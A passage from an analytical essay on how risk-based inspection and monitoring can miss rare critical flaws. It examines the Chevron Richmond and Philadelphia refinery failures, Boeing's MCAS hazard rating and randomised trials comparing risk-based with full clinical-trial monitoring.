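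Sulphur compounds in the oil had corroded the steel. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast in these conditions as steel with more, and the specification for this pipe set no minimum silicon content. Inspectors usually measure corrosion at elbows and other fittings, where turbulent flow tends to wear the metal fastest. But fittings generally contain more silicon than straight pipe of this type, so most of the readings came from the parts that corroded slowly. In 2011 Chevron added 12 measurement points on straight pipe, but none on the 52-inch component.

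An inspector had measured that component in 2002, after a colleague's study showed that the line was running hotter, and found that the component had lost a third of its wall thickness. The reading counted as an extra under Chevron's guidelines, so it went into the database as a note rather than a measurement, and nobody inspected the component again.

That single reading would not have been enough for a good forecast. The component lost about 33% of its original thickness in its first 26 years and another 57% in its last ten, when it corroded about four and a half times as fast. The temperature had risen, and Chevron had also been refining crude oil with more sulphur. A forecast based on the average rate up to 2002 would have predicted that the wall would stay above 0.14 inches, the thickness that triggered an engineering review, until about 2020. If corrosion was steady over the last decade,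 a second reading in 2007 would have shown about 0.12 inches.

Specialists at Chevron had warned about this kind of failure repeatedly. In 2003, after a similar pipe failed at Chevron's Salt Lake City refinery, company experts recommended that refineries inspect every component in high-risk lines. The Salt Lake City pipe had corroded five times as fast as the places where inspectors were measuring. For the Richmond line itself, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Interim Investigation Report Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013) counts at least six recommendations in ten years to inspect it more thoroughly or replace it with better steel. They included the following:

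- In 2002 the inspector who had measured the component recommended replacing the line at the next major shutdown, in 2007. Chevron replaced only the section beyond the pumps.
- In 2006 a team at Richmond recommended sensors that would cover the whole line. Chevron installed them on a small part of it, and they proved unreliable.
- In 2009 the company's metallurgists again recommended inspecting every component, and their ranking put this line in the highest class. The refinery's engineers asked to replace the line in 2011 instead, and the planners refused.

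The planners relied on the database, which indicated that the line would last until 2016. Their rules excluded work that existing measurements didn't support, even if the purpose of the work was to take measurements. The refinery scored proposed work by severity and likelihood only after the work had passed these rules, so the request to replace the line was never scored.

Chevron was also inconsistent in 2011 about applying results from one part of the line to the rest. Engineers had calculated that one small component could safely thin to 0.036 inches, and Chevron used this figure to justify a lower alert threshold for the whole 8-inch line. In the same shutdown, workers found parts of the adjoining 12-inch line so thin that they had to replace them. The two lines were the same age and specification and carried the same oil, so this was a reason to inspect the 8-inch line further, but nobody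 inspected all of it.

Richmond resembles the Shuttle O-ring case in part, because experts had put the pipe in the top class and managers didn't act on the ranking. But NASA's managers knew the O-rings had been damaged, while Chevron's planners had readings that showed the pipe was sound.

### Philadelphia, 2019

The Philadelphia elbow was in a unit that used highly toxic hydrofluoric acid to make a component of petrol. It burst early on 21 June 2019, and the escaping propane caught fire two minutes later. Three explosions followed, and the largest threw a 38,000-pound piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River. About 5,200 pounds of acid escaped from the equipment. Five workers and a firefighter had minor injuries, and one estimate put the property damage at $750 million. Within a week, the company announced that it would close the refinery.

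Hydrofluoric acid forms a film on carbon steel that slows further corrosion, but the film protects less well if the steel contains much nickel or copper. The elbow's combined nickel and copper content was about 17 times the limit that corrosion researchers recommended in 2003. The walls of the adjacent piping were still about 0.3 inches thick.

The elbow was stamped "WPB", the grade that the plant's designers had specified in the early 1970s, so anyone who relied on the stamp would have taken it for ordinary steel. Underneath, investigators found a faint older stamp that appeared to read "YOLOY", the trade name of an alloy with added nickel and copper. Somebody had restamped the elbow before it was installed.

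The inspection plan dated from 1973 and assumed uniform corrosion. The refinery's successive owners increased the number of measuring points on this circuit from 41 in 2002 to 141 in 2019, but still had none on the elbow. Jechura, an outside expert, told WHYY for *Faulty, old pipe caused PES refinery explosion* that "you can't check every square inch of pipe". He added that elbows are among the places most vulnerable to corrosion, so the usual rule of thumb would have favoured inspecting this one.

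The warnings concerned the whole industry. In 1993 two engineers at Phillips Petroleum described similar failures going back to 1980, including a straight pipe that failed after four years while the fittings beside it had hardly corroded. By 2007 API's guidance for these units mentioned that the steel's composition could make corrosion up to five times as fast. In the 2013 edition, API told refiners to inspect new pipe more closely if it didn't meet the recommended limits, but gave no clear instructions for pipe already in service. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that neither the last owner nor the previous one, Sunoco, had ever inspected every carbon steel component in the unit.

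### Why a few samples miss the unusual part

Grouping similar parts saves a great deal of work. If a hundred lengths of pipe corrode at the same rate, an inspector can assess all of them from a few measurements. But those few measurements can hardly test whether the pipes do corrode at the same rate.

Suppose a circuit has 100 parts, and 99 of them each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year. The last part contains the wrong steel and has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The circuit is then 11 times as likely to fail as its ranking implies, and that part accounts for 91% of the probability. Ten measurements taken at random have a 90% chance of missing it. If they miss it, the inspectors will have ten good readings and may lower their estimate further.

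Inspectors can therefore miss the unusual part, because its group is ranked low and gets few measurements, which they probably take on other parts. In the two-class model, this part belongs to the hidden critical share. Nuclear regulators had the opposite worry, that low-ranked parts could be unimportant individually but important together.

Measuring more components at random improves the chance of finding a problem only slowly. If inspectors had chosen randomly among the 4,600 components at Richmond, they would have needed to measure 53% of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four that were corroding abnormally. For the same chance of finding all four, they would have needed to measure nearly 99%.

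### Inspecting every component

As a remedy, Chevron's specialists proposed measuring every component in susceptible lines once, instead of relying on samples. They still used triage to choose the lines, ranking carbon steel above 600°F in the top class. A part's composition doesn't change, so after one complete inspection a refiner can go back to measuring a few points, as long as they include the parts found to be thin.

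A complete inspection is slow and expensive. Workers usually have to strip the insulation to find the welds that separate one component from the next. Hot pipe is difficult to measure accurately, and Chevron's database classed anything above 450°F as too hot to inspect safely during operation, so most of the work has to wait for a shutdown. The refinery's reliability department considered the programme important but didn't think its normal staff and budget were enough to carry it out.

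If inspecting 4,600 components had a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $750 million loss, a refiner could justify spending up to about $16,000 per component. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the limit would be about $1,600. The probabilities are guesses, and the figures leave out injuries and harm to neighbours, but an inspection that finds only four bad parts in 4,600 may still be worth its cost.

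The alternative is to make the parts alike by using steel with at least 9% chromium, which resists sulphur much better than carbon steel and varies less from one component to the next. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers a few measuring points sufficient for this steel. A few points may not be enough, though, when conditions differ along a line. In February 2012 a pipe of this steel failed at BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, in a section that normally had no flow, where corrosive gas had collected. Inspectors had been measuring the elbows on either side of that section.

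After the Philadelphia accident, API changed its guidance for units that use hydrofluoric acid. Since 2021 it has required refiners to inspect every carbon steel component and weld at least once in the zones prone to this corrosion. According to the guidance, most of the refiners who had already done so found places that needed repair or replacement.

The rule for sulphur corrosion is weaker. The Board asked API to require refiners either to inspect every component of a susceptible line or to replace the line. API's 2019 revision recommends thickness surveys and permanent measuring points on low-silicon parts, but does not require them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) accepts this as an adequate alternative, on the grounds that companies that follow the advice should be able to prevent another failure like Richmond's. However, companies remain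 free to reject the advice, as Chevron's planners were when they received good advice before the Richmond failure.

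## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rated too low

Chevron's planners could ignore their specialists' ranking, but an aircraft manufacturer has to act on a hazard's severity class, which determines how reliable a system must be and which safety analyses engineers must do. In 2012 Boeing gave too low a class to the unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on its new 737 MAX. Unintended activations contributed to crashes in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

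### How a severity class becomes a requirement

To have a new American airliner certified by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the manufacturer carries out a *functional hazard assessment*. Its engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or worked at the wrong moment. They class each failure by how severe its effect would be, and failures with more severe effects have to be rarer.

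| Class | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Detailed failure analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | Not required |
| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work | 1 in 100,000 | Not usually required |
| Hazardous | So much work or distress that the crew may make mistakes | 1 in 10 million | Required |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft can't continue to fly and land safely | 1 in a billion | Required |

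The detailed analysis has two parts: the first half of an FMECA, and a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Each step up the severity scale cuts the permitted probability of failure a hundredfold, so engineers who rate a hazard one class too low may accept a failure rate a hundred times too high. If they rate a hazardous failure as major, they can usually also skip the detailed analysis, where they would be most likely to find the mistake.

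### How Boeing rated MCAS

The MAX was a new version of a 1960s design, with larger engines. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* explains that Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In tight turns at high speed, the pilot felt less resistance from the control column than the rules required. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) corrected this by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing on the tail, to lower the nose. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

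In late 2012 Boeing's pilots tested unintended activation in a simulator, and the company classed it as major in normal flight and hazardous in the wider range of speeds and manoeuvres that airliners seldom enter. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, describes how Boeing met the stricter limit for hazardous failures. Boeing multiplied the probability of a failure by the probability that the aircraft would be in that wider range, which it took to be 1 in 1,000. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would then have been low enough, although even the limit for a major failure is stricter than that. The panel thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

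The rating made a single sensor acceptable. Boeing later reported 25 activations of the stall warning on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack sensors. That rate, about one in 10 million hours, is a hundredth of the limit for a major hazard. It is close to the limit for a hazardous one, although manufacturers generally use two sensors for those, and a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic one.

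### The pilots in the assessment

The major rating depended on how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both crash investigations, examined this part of Boeing's analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The report lists four of Boeing's assumptions: pilots would easily recognise the problem and counter it with ordinary control movements, need no exceptional skill or strength, act at once to relieve the force on the column, and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions for all its models and that they came from FAA guidance.

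Under the guidance, test pilots should also allow one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in those four seconds, and Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that much movement without trouble.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took much longer to respond than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. Pilots on an ordinary flight, unlike test pilots, don't know which fault is coming.

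Boeing's own tests gave the four-second figure some support. The House Transportation Committee reports that pilots in the simulator typically reacted in about four seconds, but that one test pilot in 2012 took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents from 2015 to 2018 but did not tell the FAA, whose rules did not specifically require it to.

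The simulator test also made the fault easier to recognise than it would be in flight. Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading, so the test left out the other alerts that a false reading triggers. These include the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

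Crews responded very differently on three flights. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was happening, switched off the electric stabilizer controls and landed safely. On the flight that crashed, MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the force on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the legal limit of 75. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the electric controls, but the nose was still trimmed downwards and they had to keep pulling. The electric controls later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

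Boeing's rating assumed that every crew would recover. If a sensor fails once in 10 million hours and the limit for crashes is one in a billion hours, crews have to recover at least 99 times out of 100. Only one of these three crews recovered. Investigators examined these flights because of the crashes, so the flights don't give a fair estimate of the recovery rate, but they are hard to reconcile with a rate of at least 99%.

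### A rating that didn't follow the design

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where flight tests had shown that the aircraft handled badly near a stall.

| | Original design | After March 2016, at low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one activation could move the stabilizer | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to reach that limit | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Share of the 4.2 degrees physically possible | 14% | 60% |

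In the original design, MCAS reached its limit before the pilot was assumed to respond, but in the new design it could keep moving the stabilizer for another five seconds after that point. If the pilots used their trim switches and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS activated again five seconds later. Two uncorrected activations could push the stabilizer as far as it would go.

Boeing reviewed the rating and decided to keep it, reasoning that unintended activation was more dangerous at high speed, where the limit had barely changed. Boeing said that pilots had tried the full low-speed movement of 2.5 degrees in the simulator and rated it minor, but accident investigators concluded that the tests had never gone that far. Boeing's engineers also discussed repeated activations and decided that they were no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each one fully.

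According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing last updated the formal safety assessment for revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had told some of the FAA's flight-test staff about the change, but specialists who relied on the safety assessment could easily have missed it.

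A second analysis went out of date because it covered only the worst case. Boeing had studied what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already judged that combination catastrophic, so it didn't revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a single false reading much more dangerous, and a single fault is far more likely than two at once. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA stop accepting an analysis of one worst case as a substitute for analyzing the others.

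A hazard rating needs a fresh review whenever engineers change a figure it depends on, such as how far or how fast the stabilizer can move. Reviewing ratings on a fixed schedule alone, as nuclear operators do, would not have been enough for MCAS, which changed a year before the aircraft's certification.

### The company rated its own hazard

Aircraft manufacturers assess the safety of their own designs, much as NASA's designers usually wrote the arguments for keeping their own critical items. The FAA also lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve work on its behalf. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Transportation Committee. The FAA at first kept the right to approve the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before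 certification. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500.

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. On the morning in 2016 when Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House Transportation Committee couldn't establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

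Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly named the function to regulators and customers and had called it new. The committee accepts that the FAA received such information, but argues that Boeing played down its importance. The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly supports both accounts. It found that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but that the information was scattered among documents and groups, which made the system's implications hard to see. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, told a House hearing that the certification system was not broken but could improve, Good Morning America reported.

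The evidence of a commercial motive mostly concerns how Boeing described MCAS, not how it chose the severity class. Boeing had classed unintended activation as major months before the 2013 meeting. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone deliberately lowered the class, in the way that some public buyers deliberately keep contract values below a threshold.

An independent assessor might well have made the same mistake in 2012, because the assumption about pilots came from the FAA's own guidance. Updating the paperwork in 2016 would not have been enough either, because Boeing reconsidered the rating then and relied on the same assumption. Assuming more realistic response times would probably have raised the hazard class, whoever did the rating. Independence might still have helped. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that if the FAA's engineers had known the details, they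 would probably have asked for a special study of this unusual use of the stabilizer. That study would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, has a more basic criticism of rankings like these. She argues that many accidents in complex systems happen when every part works as intended but the parts interact dangerously. FMECA can miss these accidents, and rating individual parts more accurately would not help.

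One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software took the signal from their sensors to mean the craft had landed. It then shut down the engines while the lander was still well above the ground. The legs, sensors and software probably all worked as specified.

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Then they draw a diagram of the people and software that control each process, the commands they can give and the information they get back. Next they consider four ways each command could be unsafe, illustrated here for MCAS.

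| Problem with the command | Example for MCAS |
|---|---|
| It is missing | No nose-down command as the aircraft approaches a stall |
| It comes when it shouldn't | A nose-down command in a normal climb |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A second command before the pilots have corrected the first |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The stabilizer keeps moving after the angle of attack has fallen |

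Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could arise. A false sensor reading could cause a nose-down command in a normal climb. A second command could follow because the pilots had used their trim switches, which reset MCAS. The pilots might not understand why the nose kept dropping, since their manual didn't mention MCAS. This analysis is easy to write after the crashes, but it doesn't require anyone to first estimate how quickly pilots react or classify the hazard.

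STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, and Leveson doubts that software errors and human decisions have meaningful ones. This avoids false precision, but it leaves a reviewer with a long list of scenarios and no numerical way to decide which to check first. A reviewer with limited time still has to set priorities, and may again rate a hazard too low.

### Can older methods cover interactions?

Defenders of the older methods can reply that these methods aren't limited to single parts. A fault tree can combine equipment failures with human errors, and US rules already required engineers to consider systems in relation to one another. The NTSB notes that the required analysis also had to cover the warnings the crew would see and the action they would have to take. The Joint Authorities Technical Review mostly recommends doing this kind of analysis properly, by tracing each false input through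 every system it affects and including the crew's workload. But it adds that tools designed for merely complicated systems may not be enough for complex ones, such as an aircraft with its crew.

The MAX crashes offer evidence both for and against conventional failure analysis. MCAS responded to its input as designed, and the danger came from its interaction with the pilots and the other alerts. But the events began with a faulty sensor, which is where a conventional failure analysis would start. Boeing didn't have to do that analysis for MCAS because its hazard was rated major, so the crashes are weak evidence that the analysis would have failed.

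Few studies compare STPA directly with other methods, and their results don't agree. In a comparison published in 2019, Sardar Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results. Leveson cites a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute in which analysts applied several methods to a nuclear plant design without knowing that an accident had already happened there. She reports that only STPA found the scenario behind it. Each comparison covers a single design, and the analysts' skill may have mattered as much as the method.

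### What the rules now require

The FAA's review of the modified aircraft (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated activation as the second. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the safety assessment of a critical design feature. The act also forbids managers from interfering with employees who do certification work for the FAA. Congress told the FAA to require safety assessments that use realistic pilot response times for significant changes to an existing design.

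In August 2024 the FAA also rewrote its general rule on system safety, as an expert group had first advised more than twenty years earlier. The old rule distinguished only between failures that would prevent a safe landing and less serious ones. The new rule sets separate requirements for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures, and prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophic one. But if engineers rate a hazard as only major, as Boeing did with MCAS, the rule still allows a single failure to cause it.

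## Clinical trials: targeted checking tested against full checking

Investigators could explain why Boeing's rating of MCAS was wrong, but they couldn't rerun the certification with every hazard fully analysed to see what would have changed. Medical researchers can run a similar experiment. A large trial may involve a hundred hospitals, so researchers can randomly split them into two groups, have monitors check nearly everything in one group and only selected items in the other, and compare the problems that remain.

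### What monitors check

A trial's *sponsor* is the organisation responsible for it, and its *sites* are the hospitals and clinics that treat the patients. In *on-site monitoring*, the sponsor sends monitors to the sites to inspect consent forms, confirm that the patients exist and were eligible, and check whether staff are following the protocol. Much of the work is *source data verification*, in which monitors compare the trial's records with the patients' medical files.

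In *risk-based monitoring*, the sponsor makes fewer site visits and concentrates on the data and sites that seem to matter most. Its staff usually also do *central monitoring*, checking the incoming data remotely for gaps and odd patterns.

### Two randomised comparisons

In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) describe ADAMON, an experiment inside 11 non-commercial trials. They randomly assigned 213 sites to intensive or risk-adapted monitoring. At the intensive sites, monitors verified all the data for every patient.

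At the other sites, the amount of checking depended on the trial's risk. In low-risk trials, monitors visited each site once, checked that every patient recruited so far had consented, and verified other key data for at least a fifth of them. In medium-risk trials, they generally visited each site at least once a year and verified key data for at least a fifth of its patients. If a site had noticeable problems, they visited at least three times a year and verified key data for at least half of its patients. They also verified everything for one patient at each medium-risk site, to catch mistakes that staff were repeating. This resembles the division of effort that did best in the two-class model, which was to check flagged steps closely but still look at the rest.

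Independent auditors who didn't know how each site had been monitored then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They counted the patients with at least one major uncorrected problem in consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of the trial's outcome, or reporting of serious adverse events, such as a life-threatening reaction.

OPTIMON, a similar French experiment by Valérie Journot and colleagues, covered 22 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. It counted the same kinds of problem except those in treatment. Klatte (2022) gives the results in *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*.

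| | ADAMON | OPTIMON |
|---|---|---|
| Sites assigned at random | 213 | 83 |
| Patients analysed | 1,618 | 759 |
| Patients with a major problem, risk-adapted monitoring | 59% | 40% |
| Patients with a major problem, intensive monitoring | 64% | 34% |
| Margin: how much worse risk-adapted monitoring could be | Odds 1.8 times as high | 11% |
| Upper confidence limit | Odds 1.4 times as high | 22% |
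| Intensive monitoring relative to risk-adapted | 2.7 times the hours on site | 3.4 times the cost |

When Brosteanu and colleagues compared sites within each of ADAMON's 11 trials, they found almost no difference between risk-adapted and full monitoring. The odds of a major problem under risk-adapted monitoring were 0.96 times the odds under full monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.39. The raw percentages favored risk-adapted monitoring more strongly, but the two groups had different mixes of patients from the 11 trials.

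### What "not inferior" means

Both experiments were *non-inferiority* studies, in which researchers set a margin in advance for how much worse the cheaper method may be. They call the method non-inferior if the data rule out that it is worse by more than this margin. ADAMON passed this test. OPTIMON didn't, but its estimate was too imprecise to show whether risk-adapted monitoring is worse.

A finding of non-inferiority rules out only differences larger than the chosen margin. Brosteanu and colleagues had expected major problems in 5% to 10% of patients, and their margin would have allowed a rise from 7% to 12%. The actual figure was about 60%. If 64% of patients have a major problem under intensive monitoring, the same margin allows 76% under risk-adapted monitoring. The data suggest a smaller difference, with intensive monitoring reducing the share of patients with a major problem by at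 most 8.2 percentage points.

ADAMON also had no unmonitored sites, so the comparison cannot show whether intensive monitoring itself works. If even the most thorough monitoring prevents few problems, a method that takes half the effort can easily match it, and that match would be little evidence that checking is valuable.

There is some evidence that this happened. Patients who joined a site later had no fewer problems than those who joined earlier, so visits didn't seem to teach staff to avoid mistakes. Monitors did get some mistakes corrected, and 69% of the consent problems they reported were gone by the time of the audit. But auditors still found consent problems for 210 patients, and monitors had already reported problems for 134 of them. Sponsors often knew about flaws that remained, as NASA did with the Shuttle's O-rings. Some flaws also can't be corrected, such as a missed blood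 test that was due before treatment. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blame trial protocols with needlessly complicated rules, which monitoring would not simplify.

ADAMON also excluded high-risk trials, because their risk-adapted plan was almost as extensive as full monitoring. Its result therefore applies to trials where the risk to patients was comparatively low.

*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, Cochrane's summary of a systematic review that covered research up to March 2021, combines the two experiments. Patients under risk-adapted monitoring were 1.03 times as likely to have a major or critical problem as those under full monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. Cochrane is "moderately certain" that risk-based monitoring is not inferior. Klatte, who led the review, is more cautious in the full text and says that formally demonstrating this would require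 more studies. The caution seems right, because the interval allows for a third more patients with a major or critical problem.

The combined figure also doesn't show how the results differed by kind of problem. In OPTIMON, 12% of patients under risk-adapted monitoring had a major eligibility problem, compared with 6% under intensive monitoring. Major consent problems were less common under risk-adapted monitoring (7%) than under intensive monitoring (10%), perhaps because staff in the risk-adapted group checked signatures remotely.

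In ADAMON, auditors found 290 serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all. Sites had never reported 31% of those found under risk-adapted monitoring and 18% of those found under intensive monitoring, or about six and three events per hundred audited patients, respectively. This was not the main comparison, and the percentages don't adjust for differences between trials. But if the difference is real, intensive monitoring helps with one of the flaws that matter most, because a safety committee can't respond to reactions that sites don't report.

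### Testing the warning signs

ADAMON tested fewer visits, attention to key data, checks on a sample of patients, and extra visits to problem sites together. Sampling may explain much of its success. Monitors found problems in 62% of the patients they checked at intensive sites and 64% of those they checked at the others, so a sample gave about the same picture as a full check. Sampling works well when a site makes the same mistake with many patients, but poorly for rare exceptions, like the one pipe elbow made of the wrong steel.

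*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports TEMPER, a study that tested the ranking itself in three large cancer trials. Staff in these trials already used warning signs, or "triggers", to decide which sites to visit. A site might set off a trigger by returning forms late, leaving queries unanswered, breaking the protocol or reporting unusually many adverse events. Staff could also add a "general concern" if a site worried them.

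For each of 42 visits that the triggers prompted, Stenning and colleagues arranged a visit to a matched site that had few or no triggers, had been in the trial for about as long, and had recruited a similar number of patients. Monitors followed the same plan at both sites, and a committee that didn't know which sites had been triggered reviewed how serious the problems were. The main question was how often a visit uncovered at least one major or critical problem that the sponsor didn't already know about.

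| New problems at the site | Triggered sites | Matched sites | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one major or critical problem | 88% | 81% | 7 (−8 to 23) |
| The same, without problems in renewing consent | 86% | 60% | 26 (8 to 44) |
| At least one critical problem | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |

The triggers made no clear difference on the measure chosen beforehand. The second row is more favourable. It excludes the many problems that arose when sites had to ask patients to consent again after minor updates to the list of side effects. The committee recommended this separate analysis before anyone had analysed the results, so it wasn't a response to a disappointing finding. Even so, it was a secondary analysis of only 84 visits.

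Even excluding renewed-consent problems, monitors found at least one major or critical problem at 60% of the matched sites, which gives an idea of how much a ranking can miss. This figure doesn't measure δ directly, because it counts sites where a serious flaw had already occurred, not sites where one could occur. But it does show that a low score was not a good reason to skip a visit.

Suppose a sponsor visits only the 20% of its sites with the most triggers, and critical problems are as common at the visited and unvisited sites as they were at the triggered and untriggered sites in TEMPER. The sponsor would find about a third of the sites with critical problems. That is more than the 20% it would find by choosing sites at random, but far less than the 80% that an 80/20 rule would predict.

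Most of the triggers had little value individually. Only slow answers to data queries, protocol breaches and "general concern" had even a modest association with what monitors found. Sites that recruited many patients had no more problems than others, although sponsors often use high recruitment as a reason to visit. The number of roles the site's research nurse had in the trial was a better clue. According to Klatte, visits uncovered major or critical problems at 94% of sites where the nurse had four or fewer roles, but at 48% of sites where the nurse had six. TEMPER tested many possible clues, so this one needs confirmation in other trials.

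A smaller study by Knott and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They used statistical checks to pick out 12 sites in a large international trial, and monitors found major or critical problems at 11 of them, compared with two of nine comparison sites that local coordinators had chosen as possibly troublesome. When Cochrane pooled this study with TEMPER, triggered visits were 1.83 times as likely to uncover a serious problem, but the confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 6.55. Few other tests exist. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues surveyed methods for ranking sites in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (2021), and Klatte notes that TEMPER was the only full report they found of a prospective test.

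Ranking whole studies by risk has a similar difficulty. Von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017), in *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, looked back at 43 studies that had used ADAMON's risk classes. Monitors recorded fewer problems in the high-risk studies, probably because stricter regulation had led to better preparation. High-risk studies may still deserve more attention, since a mistake in one could do more harm. But the risk class mainly reflects the consequences of a mistake, so a sponsor who uses it to predict where mistakes will occur may monitor the wrong studies.

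### What full verification costs and changes

Source data verification can account for up to 30% of a trial's costs, according to *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines I-SPY COVID, a trial of treatments for severe COVID-19 with 1,111 patients. The trial had no on-site monitoring during the pandemic. Instead, staff filled in a short checklist for each patient every day, and a central team watched the data. After the treatment groups had closed, one of the trial's funders required extensive verification, which let the researchers see what it changed.

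Monitors verified 23% of the trial's forms, covering 333 patients. They changed 1,234 of 340,532 data fields, or 0.36%. No change affected whether a patient was recorded as having died, recovered or neither. Monitors corrected the recovery date in nine cases, by a median of two days, and added two adverse events that the trial had missed. None of these changes altered the trial's conclusions. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, which is about $4,900 for each corrected field and about $550,000 for each corrected recovery date or added adverse event.

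This is strong evidence that verification would have been a poor use of money in that trial. It is weaker evidence about other trials, because I-SPY COVID had an unusually careful system for recording data. The team was also evaluating its own methods and had no comparison group that used ordinary data collection.

A randomised comparison within START, an international HIV trial, suggests that site visits can find problems that central monitoring misses. Klatte reports that all 196 sites had central monitoring and checks by their own staff, and that a randomly chosen group also had annual visits. The sponsor learned of major problems for 6.4% of patients at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. It learned of eligibility problems for 12 patients at the visited sites and one at the others. No independent auditors examined the sites afterwards, so the difference probably reflects problems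 that went unnoticed without visits, not problems that visits prevented. The visits cost about $2 million, or roughly $37,000 for each additional patient with a known problem. None of the additional problems seriously threatened patients' safety or the trial's results.

Checking less doesn't always save money. In the French study MONITORING, Fougerou-Leurent and colleagues processed the records of 126 patients twice, once after full verification and once after targeted verification, which covered only key data. Targeted verification left errors in 1.47% of all data and 0.78% of the key data. It cut the monitors' time from 317 hours to 140, but shifted some of the work to data managers, who had to send sites 587 more queries about inconsistent entries. Overall, it cost €3,081 more than full verification, though the extra cost may shrink as staff get used to the method.

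### Problems on paper and harm to patients

The experiments measured problems in a trial's conduct and records. Most of these problems don't lead to the outcomes that ultimately matter, which are harm to patients and wrong conclusions by the researchers. Of the 292 consent problems in ADAMON, 180 concerned the date beside a patient's signature, and auditors found no evidence that anyone had joined a trial unknowingly. In TEMPER, Stenning and colleagues saw nothing that suggested a serious safety issue across a trial or a bias between treatment groups.

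Whether errors distort a trial's conclusion depends more on their pattern than on their frequency. If staff sometimes record the wrong recovery date, but equally often for patients on the new drug and the old one, the comparison becomes a little less precise. If they overlook side effects only in patients on the new drug, the drug will look safer than it is, even if such errors are much rarer.

The main outcome in ADAMON and OPTIMON gives every major problem the same weight, so a patient with a misdated signature counts the same as one with an unreported life-threatening reaction. A method could therefore fail the test by missing many trivial problems even if it caught every dangerous one, or pass despite missing the dangerous ones.

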